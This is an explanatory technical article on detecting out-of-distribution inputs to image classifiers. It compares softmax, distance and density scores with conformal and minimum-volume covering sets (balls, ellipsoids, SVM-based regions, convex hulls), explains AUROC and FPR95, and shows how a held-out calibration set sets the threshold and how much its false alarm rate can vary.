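# Out-of-distribution detection with conformal and covering sets, compared with density, distance and softmax detectors

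## What out-of-distribution detection is and how a set becomes a test

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether an input to a trained model comes from the same source as the model's training data. Inputs from that source are in-distribution (ID), and all others are OOD. The task exists because an ordinary classifier cannot reject an input. For example, a network that sorts photographs into 100 kinds of object outputs 100 probabilities that add up to one. If a photograph shows something else, such as a house number, the probabilities still add up to one, and one of the 100 kinds still gets the highest probability.

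In a standard laboratory test, a researcher trains a classifier on CIFAR-100, a collection of 60,000 tiny color photographs in 100 classes. The researcher then mixes unseen CIFAR-100 photographs with equally tiny photographs of house numbers from the SVHN collection, and checks whether a detector can flag the house numbers while letting the rest through. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) used both collections. In deployment, a flag might send the input to a person, put a machine into a safe state, or stop the model from answering.

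*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways an input can differ from the training data. In semantic shift, the input belongs to a class the model never learned. In covariate shift, the class is familiar but the image has changed, for example by blurring or a switch from photographs to cartoons. Image benchmarks mostly test semantic shift. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) counts an image as OOD only if it contains none of the training classes, so a blurred dog is still ID for a dog classifier. A detector built around familiar inputs isn't designed to separate the two kinds of shift and may well flag the blurred dog too.

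Researchers also class OOD inputs as near or far, depending on how closely they resemble the training classes. For a CIFAR-100 classifier, *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) lists CIFAR-10 (photographs of ten other kinds of object) as near-OOD and SVHN (photographs of house numbers) as far-OOD.

### Embeddings, scores and thresholds

Most of the detectors compared here use what a network computes from an image rather than the pixels themselves. A network transforms an image layer by layer, and the vector it produces at a given layer is the image's embedding. Detectors usually take the embedding from the penultimate layer. The final layer then computes one raw number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Training tends to bring the embeddings of images in the same class close together, which makes distance between embeddings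 far more informative than distance between pixels.

But training only rewards the network for distinguishing the classes in its training data. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The dog embeddings largely overlapped the cat embeddings because training had not required features that distinguish dogs from cats. A detector that uses only those embeddings cannot recover the difference.

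A detector computes a score s(x) from the embedding or the probabilities. The score is a single number that is higher for stranger inputs. It might be the distance to the nearest training embedding, or the negative of the top softmax probability. The detector then compares the score with a threshold t. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (Novello, Dalmau and Andeol, 2024) gives the rule as declaring x OOD if s(x) > t and ID otherwise.

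The absolute level of a score can be misleading without doing much harm. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average top probability of 91%, which is absurd as a measure of confidence. But a randomly chosen digit scored higher than a randomly chosen noise image about 90% of the time. A detector needs scores that order the inputs correctly and a threshold based on the scores of ID inputs.

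### Every score draws a region

Fix a score and a threshold, and the inputs that pass form a region:

R_t = {x : s(x) ≤ t}.

Raising t can only add inputs, so if t₁ ≤ t₂ then R_t₁ lies inside R_t₂. A score therefore defines a nested family of regions, like the contour lines around a valley, and choosing a threshold selects one of them.

A nested family of sets also determines a score, so choosing a family of shapes is equivalent to choosing a score. Gupta, Kuchibhotla and Ramdas (2019), in *Nested conformal prediction and quantile out-of-bag ensemble methods*, define a point's score as the smallest "radius" at which a set in the family contains it. Their sets contain possible labels, but the same argument applies to embeddings. Balls of growing radius around the average training embedding give the distance to that average as the score, while ellipsoids give a distance that weights some directions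 more than others.

So a softmax detector also has an acceptance region, even if it is only implicit. In one ImageNet comparison by Bitterwolf and colleagues, keeping 95% of ID images meant accepting every image whose top probability reached 38%. With two classes, the probabilities depend on which side of a flat boundary the embedding lies and how far it is from that boundary, so the acceptance region is everything outside a band around the boundary. An embedding can therefore lie arbitrarily far from all the training data and still pass, if it is far enough from the boundary. This is one way a cat-dog classifier can be confident about an airplane, an example Li and colleagues use.

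Set-based methods define the region explicitly. The designer picks a shape meant to fit the ID embeddings, such as a ball, an ellipsoid or a union of several pieces, then uses held-out ID examples to size it for a chosen coverage, the probability that a new ID embedding falls inside. The result is a covering set. Choosing the size with conformal prediction can guarantee the coverage on average if the held-out examples and the new ID inputs are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution.

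A region with known coverage defines a hypothesis test. Novello and colleagues take the null hypothesis to be that a new input comes from the ID distribution, and they reject it if the input falls outside the region. The developer has plenty of examples from the ID distribution and can use them to control how often the test flags ID inputs. But the alternative hypothesis covers every other distribution, so how often the test accepts out-of-distribution inputs depends on which ones it receives, and ID data alone can't control that rate.

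### Counting the errors

The false alarm rate is the share of ID inputs that the detector flags, which is one minus the coverage. The miss rate is the share of OOD inputs it accepts. Power is one minus the miss rate. Suppose a detector gives ten ID images and ten OOD images these scores:

- ID: 2, 5, 8, 11, 14, 17, 21, 26, 33, 47
- OOD: 19, 24, 29, 38, 42, 51, 58, 66, 73, 90

Four thresholds give four different tests:

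| Threshold t | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18 | 40% (21, 26, 33 and 47 flagged) | 0% |
| 30 | 20% (33 and 47 flagged) | 30% (19, 24 and 29 accepted) |
| 33 | 10% (47 flagged) | 30% (19, 24 and 29 accepted) |
| 47 | 0% | 50% (19, 24, 29, 38 and 42 accepted) |

Papers mostly report two summary numbers. One is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that a random OOD input scores as stranger than a random ID input. There are 100 ID–OOD pairs here. The five highest OOD scores each exceed all ten ID scores, which accounts for 50 pairs. The score 19 exceeds six ID scores, 24 exceeds seven, 29 exceeds eight, and 38 and 42 exceed nine each. The OOD score is therefore higher in 89 of the 100 pairs, so AUROC is 89%. Random guessing would get 50%. In Li and colleagues' three-class experiment, the detector of dogs, which used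 a distance between embeddings, got 53.7%.

FPR95 is the miss rate at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs. With only ten ID images, accepting at least 95% means accepting all ten, so t must be 47, the highest ID score, and FPR95 is 50%. Lowering that one score to 33 would reduce FPR95 to 30% but raise AUROC only from 89% to 91%. Real test sets are thousands of times larger, but FPR95 still depends on the upper tail of the ID scores, while AUROC averages over all pairs of ID and OOD scores.

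A detector can therefore have a good AUROC but a poor FPR95. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) tested ODIN, a softmax-based detector, on a CIFAR-10 classifier. With images of house numbers as the OOD data, ODIN's AUROC was 89.9%, but the threshold that accepted 95% of ID images also accepted 50.9% of the house numbers. The same threshold accepted only 4.3% of images from Tiny ImageNet, a collection of everyday objects.

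For the CIFAR-100 case, Alkhatib and Tay (2026) report in *Contrastive Conformal Sets* that a plain softmax detector had an AUROC of 78.3% and an FPR95 of 54.4% on house numbers. The figures were almost the same on CIFAR-10, the near-OOD set, at 79.7% and 56.5%. "Near" and "far" describe the images, and the far ones may be no easier for a particular detector to flag.

Neither the AUROC nor the FPR95 depends on how common OOD inputs are. If 100 of 10,000 inputs were house numbers, that softmax detector, with its false alarm rate set at 5%, would flag about 46 of them along with 495 ordinary photographs. More than nine in ten alarms would be false.

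FPR95 is the more useful of the two for comparing set-based detectors with the others, because it is the miss rate of a region that covers 95% of ID inputs. Every detector, even one not designed around regions, is given a region with the same coverage, so FPR95 compares only where the regions lie. Benchmarks normally set the 95% threshold from the ID test scores themselves, so even a softmax detector gets the correct coverage without having to calibrate for it. A better FPR95 is therefore evidence of a better-shaped region but not of better calibration, which is the other benefit of covering sets.

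### One label, two quantities

FPR95 stands for "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate", and its meaning depends on which class counts as positive. If ID is the positive class, a false positive is an OOD input accepted as ID. If OOD is the positive class, a false positive is an ID input flagged as OOD, and the threshold is set to flag 95% of OOD inputs.

Both versions are in current use. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced ODIN, treats ID as the positive class, as do Alkhatib and Tay and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026). Hendrycks and colleagues (2018), Novello and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues treat OOD as the positive class. In *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023), Becktor, Schöller and colleagues sorted several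 well-known papers by convention and found that they cite one another but switch between the two without explanation. Everyday terms can be just as confusing. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) defines the metric as the share of OOD samples mistaken for ID, but then calls it a measure of "false alarms".

Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that AUROC stays the same if the classes are swapped and the sign of the score is reversed. FPR95 does change. In the worked example, catching at least 95% of the ten OOD images means catching all of them. This requires a threshold just below 19, which also flags four of the ten ID images, so this version of FPR95 is 40%. The earlier version, the miss rate at 95% ID acceptance, was 50%. If the OOD image that scored 19 had scored 4 instead, the earlier version would stay at 50%, but this version would rise from 40% to 90%.

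Hendrycks and colleagues report 62.7% for a CIFAR-100 softmax detector, and Alkhatib and Tay report 54.4%. The lower figure does not show that the second detector was better, because the two figures measure different errors. The first is the share of familiar images flagged, averaged over several OOD datasets, and the second is the share of house-number images accepted.

Treating ID as the positive class is also more practical, because the threshold then depends only on ID data, which a developer has. If OOD is the positive class instead, setting the threshold requires OOD examples, and each OOD dataset needs a different threshold. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues object to this practice because a deployed system has to use a single threshold, chosen before anyone knows which OOD inputs it will receive. From here on, FPR95 means only the miss rate at 95% ID acceptance.

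### Sets of inputs and sets of labels

Conformal prediction is usually used to predict labels rather than to detect out-of-distribution inputs. It takes an input, such as an image, and returns a set of labels that contains the correct one with, say, 90% probability. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) illustrates this with photographs of fox squirrels. An easy photograph might get one label and a hard one several. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) likewise presents the method as a way to build a set for an unknown label from a known input.

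OOD detection uses much the same method, but the set contains embeddings instead of labels, and the detector checks whether the new input's embedding falls inside. A guarantee for one kind of set does not replace a guarantee for the other. For example, if the input to a CIFAR-100 label-set predictor is an image of a house number, the set can contain only labels from the 100 object names, none of them correct. The predictor's 90% guarantee covers only images from the calibration source, so it does not apply to this one. If the classifier is confidently wrong, the set may even shrink to a single label, which an unsuspecting user would read as certainty.

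The two uses borrow from each other. Angelopoulos and Bates include outlier detection among the extensions of the method, and Novello and colleagues use scores designed for OOD detection to build label sets.

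## Fitting a single region: balls, ellipsoids and minimum volume

Many different regions have the same coverage. If ID embeddings were single numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution, the interval from −1.96 to 1.96 would hold 95% of them, and so would the range below 1.645. A detector built on either region would flag 5% of ID inputs, but the two would catch different outliers. Without outliers to test on, a designer needs another reason to prefer one. The usual choice is the region with the least volume.

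### The smallest region is a density level set

Let P be the distribution of ID embeddings and α the false alarm rate the designer will tolerate. The minimum-volume problem is to choose a region S that solves

minimise vol(S) subject to P(S) ≥ 1 − α.

Volume means length in one dimension and area in two. In the example above, the solution is the interval from −1.96 to 1.96, which has length 3.92. The half-line has the same coverage but infinite length.

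Suppose P has a density p, and let L be the level set {x : p(x) ≥ λ}, with λ chosen so that L has coverage of exactly 1 − α. Take any rival region S with at least that coverage. To compare their volumes, ignore the part they share. What remains of S must hold at least as much probability as what remains of L. But the density is below λ throughout the remainder of S and at least λ throughout the remainder of L, so S needs at least as much room to hold it:

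vol(L \ S) ≤ P(L \ S)/λ ≤ P(S \ L)/λ ≤ vol(S \ L).

So no rival is smaller than L. *Learning Minimum Volume Sets* (Scott and Nowak, 2006) adds that the solution isn't unique if the density equals λ over a whole area. For a uniform distribution on an interval, any 95% of the interval is a solution. The solution may also have separate parts, for example when the embeddings form two distant clusters, and no single ball or ellipsoid can match such a region.

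### Which outliers the smallest region is best against

By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, if ID embeddings have density p and outliers have density q, the most powerful test with false alarm rate α flags the inputs with the highest likelihood ratio q(x)/p(x). If the outliers are spread evenly over a large bounded area that contains the ID embeddings, q is a constant c there, and the ratio c/p(x) is highest where p is lowest. The test therefore accepts the points where p is above some threshold. This level set of p is the minimum-volume region that contains a fraction 1 − α of ID embeddings. Counting misses leads to the same region. If the large area has volume V and the test accepts a region S inside it, the miss rate is vol(S)/V, so the smallest S has the fewest misses.

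*Learning Minimum Volume Sets and Anomaly Detectors from KNN Graphs* (2016) describes the minimum-volume rule as the "uniformly most powerful test", which is true only when outliers are uniformly distributed. In *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* (2010), Blanchard, Lee and Scott state this condition and argue that most work on novelty detection implicitly assumes it. They point out that a level set can perform arbitrarily badly when outliers are far from uniform and overlap the ID data.

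Two one-dimensional cases show how much this can matter. Keep the standard normal ID distribution and the 5% false alarm rate:

- If outliers are normal with mean 3 and standard deviation 1, the likelihood ratio rises steadily with x. The best test flags everything above 1.645 and misses 8.8% of outliers. The minimum-volume interval misses 14.9%, because it spends half its false alarms on the left tail, where there are almost no outliers.
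- If outliers are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, they sit in the middle of the ID data. The best test flags a narrow band around zero and catches 47% of them. The minimum-volume interval catches essentially none.

A weaker argument for small regions doesn't assume that outliers are uniform. If the outlier density never exceeds M, the miss rate is at most M × vol(S). Shrinking the region therefore limits the misses for any outliers that are spread out enough. For tightly clustered outliers, M is large and the bound may exceed 100%.

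Using the likelihood ratio itself requires knowing something about q. Blanchard and colleagues show that labeled outliers aren't necessary. Suppose a deployed system collects unlabeled inputs, of which an unknown share π are outliers. The density of this mixture divided by the ID density is

(1 − π) + π q(x)/p(x),

which rises and falls with the likelihood ratio as long as π is above zero. A classifier trained to separate the ID sample from the unlabeled sample can therefore learn the best test, without anyone knowing π. It can even find outliers in the middle of the ID data, since a large number of them would make the mixture denser there than the ID data alone. But the designer has to wait for a sample of real traffic, and the resulting test is tuned to the outliers in that sample. A region fitted to ID data alone is available before deployment.

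### Why designers fix a shape in advance

Since the minimum-volume region is a level set of the density, an obvious method is to estimate the density and threshold it at the right level. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) states that this approach generally needs the most samples, because estimating the full density amounts to estimating the level sets for every α and then using only one. Without assumptions about the form of the density, the number of samples required grows exponentially with the dimension.

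The alternative is to choose a family of shapes, such as all balls, and look for its smallest member with the required coverage. How much data this takes depends on the flexibility of the family, which statisticians measure by its VC dimension. In d dimensions, the VC dimension of balls is d + 1. For ellipsoids it is about d²/2. Scott and Nowak prove that the smallest region in the family, chosen on n examples with a small allowance for sampling error, has close to the right coverage and is no larger than the family's true optimum, except with probability at most

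8 n^V exp(−nε²/128),

where V is the VC dimension and the coverage falls short by at most 2ε. The guarantee assumes nothing about the distribution, and it is very loose. For balls in 512 dimensions, it takes about 530 million examples to push this probability below 5% with a shortfall of at most ten percentage points. Setting the boundary with held-out data gets the coverage right with far fewer examples, whatever the shape. It does nothing to make the region small.

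### Balls and ellipsoids

The center of the ball is usually the average ID embedding or the embedding of one chosen input, and the radius is set to give the required coverage. The computation is trivial because it only requires calculating one distance per example and sorting the distances.

A ball fits well if the embeddings vary equally in every direction. Otherwise it has to be wide enough for the directions with the most variation, so it encloses empty space in the others. Suppose the embeddings are normal in 512 dimensions, with standard deviation 1 in half of the directions and 0.5 in the rest. The ball that holds 95% of them has more than 10²⁶ times the volume of the smallest ellipsoid that holds 95%.

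An ellipsoid has the form

(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) ≤ r²,

where μ is the mean and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how much the embeddings vary in each direction and how their coordinates vary together. The square root of the left side is the Mahalanobis distance, itself a well-known OOD score. For normally distributed embeddings, the ellipsoid with the true mean and covariance is exactly the minimum-volume region. For other distributions it may enclose a lot of empty space, such as the hollow of a curved cloud or the gap between clusters.

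Ellipsoids also need more data and computation than balls. In 512 dimensions, Σ has 131,328 distinct entries, and the usual estimate can't be inverted with 512 or fewer examples. Computing the estimate takes on the order of d² operations per example, compared with d for a ball.

If small volume were a reliable guide, replacing a ball with a much smaller ellipsoid should catch more outliers. Alkhatib and Tay ran a similar test. They centered a region on the embedding of one photograph (the anchor) and sized it to hold 95% of the embeddings of altered copies of that photograph. They then measured the share of other photographs' embeddings that fell outside, which they call the exclusion rate. The other photographs came from the same dataset, so this isn't OOD detection, but it tests the same link between volume and exclusion. The table converts their reported volumes into geometric mean widths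 over all directions.

| Dataset | Ellipsoid's average width, as a share of the ball's | Exclusion rate, ball | Exclusion rate, ellipsoid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100 | 10% | 43.1% | 16.8% |
| STL10 | 22% | 27.0% | 87.1% |
| ImageNet100 | 59% | 65.6% | 76.3% |

On STL10 and ImageNet100, two other photograph collections, the smaller region excluded more photographs. But on CIFAR-100 the ellipsoid was on average a tenth as wide as the ball and excluded less than half as many. Alkhatib and Tay suggest this is because, in high dimensions, the other photographs tend to differ from the anchor in only a narrow range of directions, while volume counts every direction equally. A region can therefore shrink enormously along directions in which no photographs lie without excluding any. If it also stretches along the directions in which photographs do differ, it accepts more of them.

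Alkhatib and Tay prove that the smallest region with the required coverage has the highest exclusion rate, but only within a single nested family, such as balls with the same center. This result is nearly automatic, because the smaller of two nested regions excludes everything the larger one does. The proof doesn't cover comparisons between a ball and an ellipsoid, since neither has to contain the other, and they leave that case to future work. The CIFAR-100 result shows that the smallest region does not always have the highest exclusion rate.

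### Volume in 512 dimensions

Multiplying the radius of a d-dimensional ball by c multiplies its volume by cᵈ. In 512 dimensions, a common size for the embeddings of small image networks, a radius 5% too large makes the volume 1.05⁵¹² ≈ 7 × 10¹⁰ times too large. If outliers were uniform over the larger ball, shrinking it to the correct radius would detect all but about one in 70 billion of them.

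Real outliers aren't uniformly distributed, and enlarging the region usually increases the miss rate by a much smaller factor than the volume. Suppose ID embeddings are standard normal in 512 dimensions and outliers are also normal, but with a 20% larger standard deviation. About 0.003% of the outliers fall inside the ball that holds 95% of ID embeddings, and so are missed. Enlarging the ball's radius by 5% multiplies its volume by about 70 billion but raises the miss rate to only about 0.5%.

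In high dimensions, the middle of the region is also nearly empty because it has so little volume. In the same example, the 95% ball has a radius of 23.8, and about 90% of ID embeddings lie between 21.5 and 23.8 from the center. The minimum-volume region still includes the center because the density is highest there, so an outlier at the center would get the lowest possible score. This may matter if unfamiliar inputs produce weak activations, which would put their embeddings closer to the average than most ID embeddings.

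### Support vector data description and the one-class SVM

Two classical methods fit a simple shape after first transforming the data. Tax and Duin (2004), in *Support Vector Data Description*, fit a ball that may leave some training points outside at a price. With c as the center, R as the radius and φ as the transformation, the problem is to

minimise R² + C Σ ξᵢ subject to ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

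Each ξᵢ measures how far point i lies outside the ball. Increasing C penalizes points outside the ball more heavily, so the ball grows to include them, while a small C leaves distant points outside and so limits the influence of bad training examples. With no transformation, the result is an ordinary ball. Tax and Duin's method can also use examples of outliers, if available, to tighten the boundary.

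*Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution* (Schölkopf et al., 2001) introduced the one-class support vector machine (SVM), which uses a flat boundary instead. It tries to separate the transformed data from the origin by as wide a margin as possible, and it accepts x if w·φ(x) ≥ ρ. The two methods give the same region when φ comes from a Gaussian kernel, a popular choice that measures the similarity of two points by a bell curve in their distance. This kernel places every transformed point on a sphere, where a ball and a flat boundary select the same caps.

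In the original space, the boundary is a contour of a weighted sum of bell curves, each centred on one of a subset of the training points (the support vectors). It can bend around a curved cloud of points or split into several pieces, depending on the width of the bell curves. Very narrow curves produce islands around individual training points, and very wide ones produce something close to a ball. Without example outliers, choosing the width is largely guesswork. The methods also use the similarity of every pair of training points, which means 2.5 billion numbers for 50,000 points.

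Neither method minimises volume directly, because a region with a small radius after the transformation may not be small before it. Scott and Nowak cite a proof that the one-class SVM approaches a density level set as the amount of data grows. Davenport, Baraniuk and Scott (2006), in *Learning Minimum Volume Sets with Support Vector Machines*, also tried an ordinary two-class SVM with an artificially generated second class, which turns the Neyman-Pearson argument into a training procedure.

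### How close an algorithm can get to the smallest ball

A computer can easily find the smallest ball that contains every point in a given set. Finding the smallest ball that contains 95% of the points is much harder, because the algorithm also has to choose which 5% to leave out. This problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

Earlier efficient methods guaranteed a ball whose volume was within a factor of about exp(d/log d) of the best ball's. *Computing High-dimensional Confidence Sets for Arbitrary Distributions* (Gao, Shan and colleagues, 2025) gives an efficient algorithm that guarantees a region within a factor of exp(Õ(√d)), where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. Ignoring the hidden constants, in 512 dimensions the old factor is around 10³⁵ and the new one around 10¹⁰. The difference looks modest when measured by radius, with an excess of about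 16% for the old bound and about 4% for the new one.

The main obstacle is the center. A few extreme points can determine the smallest enclosing ball, so its center may be far from the average of the points inside. But if the points don't vary much in any single direction, most of them are nearly as close to their average as to the true center, and the average will do. The algorithm arranges for this to be the case:

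1. It takes a rough candidate group, namely all the points within some distance of one training point.
2. It finds the directions in which the group varies most and compresses them by a factor of √d.
3. It fits the smallest ball with the required coverage around the average of the compressed points.
4. It reverses the compression, which turns the ball into an ellipsoid.
5. It repeats this for every candidate group and keeps the smallest ellipsoid.

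The guarantee depends on the last part of step 4. Gao and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always return a *ball* whose radius is within a factor 1 + 1/d^ε of the best, for any fixed ε > 0. An algorithm can do better relative to the best ball if it is allowed to return an ellipsoid.

These are worst-case results. The hardness proof encodes a difficult graph problem in the positions of the points, and there is no particular reason to expect a network's embeddings to have that structure. Gao and colleagues show that when the points inside the best ball vary about equally in all directions, an efficient algorithm can find a ball whose volume is within a constant factor of the best. The sample requirement is more of a practical problem, because the guarantee needs n = Ω(d²/γ²) examples, where γ is the extra coverage required of the comparison ball. With d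 = 512 and γ = 0.05, d²/γ² is about 100 million, ignoring the constant factor, which is more than a thousand times the size of CIFAR-100.

In December 2025 the same group extended the work to ellipsoids, in *Learning Confidence Ellipsoids and Applications to Robust Subspace Recovery* (Gao, Shan and colleagues, 2025). The problem is harder because an ellipsoid can be flat. If most of the points lie exactly in a flat subspace, an ellipsoid of zero volume covers them, and finding that subspace is itself NP-hard. No efficient algorithm can therefore guarantee any useful approximation for all ellipsoids. The paper gets around this by limiting the condition number β, the ratio of the longest axis to the shortest. If some ellipsoid with condition number β covers 1 − α of the points, the algorithm finds one with

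- volume at most about O(β)^(γd) times as large, and
- coverage of at least 1 − O(α/γ).

Here γ is a setting between 0 and 1 that trades volume for coverage. With β = 10, d = 512 and γ = 0.1, the precise version of the bound allows the average axis to be about 2.1 times too long, whereas approximating the ellipsoid by a ball could make it 10 times too long. But the miss allowance on ID data may grow to a constant times 10α, and an average axis 2.1 times too long still means a volume about 10¹⁶⁴ times too large. Gao and colleagues also give evidence that some dependence on β is unavoidable, assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory.

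A designer can still compute a mean and a covariance matrix and use the resulting ellipsoid, as OOD detectors normally do, but the ellipsoid comes with no strong guarantee about its size. Embeddings that are almost flat in some directions are the hard case, because small errors in those directions change the volume enormously.

### The convex hull

The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex region that contains them all. It needs no center or covariance matrix. A new point is inside if it is a weighted average of the fitted points, with non-negative weights that add up to one, and a linear program can check this. Like any convex region, the hull still fills in hollows and the gaps between clusters. It fails at its outer edge, where it leaves no margin and so excludes in-distribution points that fall just outside the fitted ones.

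On CIFAR-100, Alkhatib and Tay built a hull for each anchor photograph from the embeddings of 25 altered copies, with a target of 95% coverage. They first reduced the embeddings to 8 principal components (the 8 directions of greatest variation), because 25 points in hundreds of dimensions span a hull with no volume. When they checked 50 fresh copies of each photograph, only 49.4% fell inside its hull.

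A counting argument shows that the target was out of reach. If the 25 fitted points and one fresh point are all drawn the same way, the fresh point is outside the hull of the others exactly when it is a corner of the hull of all 26. Each of the 26 is equally likely to be the fresh one, so the chance of falling outside is the expected number of corners divided by 26. A hull with volume in 8 dimensions has at least 9 corners, so on average at least 9/26 of fresh points, or about 35%, fall outside, and coverage can't exceed about 65% for any continuous distribution. The hull usually has more than 9 corners. *Absorption probabilities for Gaussian polytopes and regular spherical simplices* (Kabluchko and Zaporozhets, 2017) derives the exact probability for normally distributed points.

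Alkhatib and Tay describe shrinking the hull until it holds 95% of the points used to build it. But the full hull contains all 25 of those points by construction, so the share inside is almost no guide to its coverage of new points. Shrinking the hull to bring that share down to 95% only lowers the true coverage further. Adding more points raises coverage slowly. By the counting argument, 95% coverage requires at least 179 points in 8 dimensions and 10,259 in 512.

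Alkhatib and Tay's regions reached 95% coverage in the same comparison, but they set the size of those regions using held-out points and did not do this for the hull. The comparison therefore doesn't show that their shapes are better than a hull. A designer could size the hull in the same way, by scoring each held-out point by how much the hull must expand to reach it and then expanding the hull enough to include the required share.

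## Setting the boundary with held-out data

In statistics, sizing a region with held-out points is called split conformal prediction. It uses only the points' scores, so it works for regions of any shape, and the proof of its guarantee takes only a few lines.

### The procedure and its proof

Suppose a developer has a collection of ID inputs and will tolerate a false alarm rate of α.

1. Split the inputs at random into a training set and a calibration set of n inputs.
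2. Fit the score on the training set only, then freeze it. For an ellipsoid, this means estimating the mean and the covariance matrix.
3. Compute the scores of the calibration inputs and sort them from smallest to largest, s₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ s₍ₙ₎.
4. Set the threshold at the k-th smallest score, where k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉.
5. Flag a new input if its score is above the threshold.

With n = 999 and α = 0.05, k is 0.95 × 1,000 = 950. The boundary passes through the calibration input with the 950th smallest score and leaves 49 calibration inputs outside.

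To see why this works, take a new ID input that is exchangeable with the calibration inputs, and suppose no two scores are equal. Sort its score together with the other n. Reordering the n + 1 inputs doesn't change their joint distribution, so the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1. It lies at or below s₍ₖ₎ exactly when its rank is at most k. Therefore

P(s(X) ≤ s₍ₖ₎) = k/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

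If no scores tie, the coverage is also below 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), because rounding up adds less than one to k. The lower bound holds even with ties. Angelopoulos and Bates give the standard proof of both bounds for label sets.

The argument uses only ranks, so it holds for any number of embedding dimensions and however well the region fits the embeddings. Choosing among all possible balls would take an enormous sample, but here the developer fixes the center and shape before looking at the calibration data and uses that data only to choose the size. With 999 held-out examples, coverage averages exactly 95%.

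The n + 1 in the formula accounts for the new input. With 20 calibration inputs, the 19th smallest score has 95% of the calibration scores at or below it, but a boundary set there covers a new input with probability only 19/21, or 90.5%. The formula picks the 20th instead, which gives 95.2%. With fewer than 19 calibration inputs, k is n + 1, so there is no kth smallest score and the only region with guaranteed 95% coverage is the whole space.

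Freezing the score before calibration matters because a mean and covariance fitted to the training embeddings tend to give them lower scores than new embeddings, so a threshold based on training scores would be too tight. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, warn that some popular anomaly detectors, including COPOD and ECOD, don't meet this requirement because they have no fixed scoring function after training. Splitting the data leaves fewer examples for fitting. Hennhöfer and colleagues' software includes cross-validation and bootstrap variants that use each example for both fitting and calibration, but these variants lack the exact guarantee.

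### The same test as a p-value

The conformal p-value of an input x is

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as s(x))/(n + 1).

Flagging x when p(x) ≤ α is the same test as before. Let ℓ = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋. Then p(x) ≤ α exactly when at most ℓ − 1 calibration scores are at least as high as s(x), so s(x) must be above the ℓ-th highest calibration score. This is the k-th lowest score, because k = n + 1 − ℓ. In the worked case, an input that scores just above the 950th calibration score has 49 scores above it and a p-value of 0.050, so the test flags it. An input that ties with the 950th has a p-value of 0.051 and is not flagged.

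P-values let a developer compare detectors whose raw scores have different units. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2022) gives the main theory. Its scores are low for strange inputs, so its inequality is reversed.

A p-value of 0.03 means that only about 3% of the calibration inputs look at least as strange as the input being tested. It does not mean a 3% probability that the input is ID, as Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConformalGuard* for a detector of phishing emails. With n calibration inputs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), however strange the input. If the ten ID scores in the first worked example (2 to 47) formed the calibration set, OOD scores of 51 and 90 would both have p-values of 1/11, or 9.1%, and a 5% test could never flag anything. Bates and colleagues acknowledge that a good probability model of the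 data may therefore be more powerful when outliers are rare but extreme.

### How far off a single calibration set can be

The 5% false alarm rate is an average over new inputs and possible calibration sets. But a deployed system usually has just one calibration set, so its false alarm rate may be higher or lower than 5%.

The size of this error follows a known law if the scores are independent draws from one continuous distribution. Let F be the cumulative distribution function of ID scores. Then F(s₁), …, F(sₙ) are n independent uniform random numbers, and the coverage of the fixed boundary, F(s₍ₖ₎), is the k-th smallest of them. The k-th smallest of n uniform numbers has a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution, so the false alarm rate has a Beta(n + 1 − k, k) distribution. For a 5% target:

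| Calibration inputs | Boundary | False alarm rate | Standard deviation | Middle 95% of calibration sets | Chance of exceeding 6% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99 | 95th score | Beta(5, 95) | 2.2 points | 1.7% to 10.0% | 28% |
| 999 | 950th score | Beta(50, 950) | 0.7 points | 3.7% to 6.4% | 8% |
| 9,999 | 9,500th score | Beta(500, 9,500) | 0.2 points | 4.6% to 5.4% | under 0.01% |

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the variance as α(1 − α)/(n + 2), so halving the standard deviation takes about four times as much data. The rank proof controls only the mean of the Beta distribution, but the chance of drawing a bad calibration set depends on the tail, as *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) explains.

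Novello and colleagues checked the law on SVHN, which includes an extra set of more than 530,000 house-number photographs. They divided these into 53 calibration sets of 10,000, used each set to calibrate a test with a 10% target false alarm rate, and measured the test's actual rate on the remaining images. The 53 rates varied around 10%, and a Beta distribution fitted to them had nearly the parameters the theory predicts, which imply a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points.

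A stricter test's false alarm rate varies more relative to its target. Bates and colleagues show that with n calibration inputs and a target rate of α, the standard deviation of the false alarm rate, as a share of the target, is roughly 1/√(nα). With 1,600 calibration inputs, a 10% test has only about a 0.5% chance of a false alarm rate above 12%, while a 1% test has about a 3% chance of one above 1.5%.

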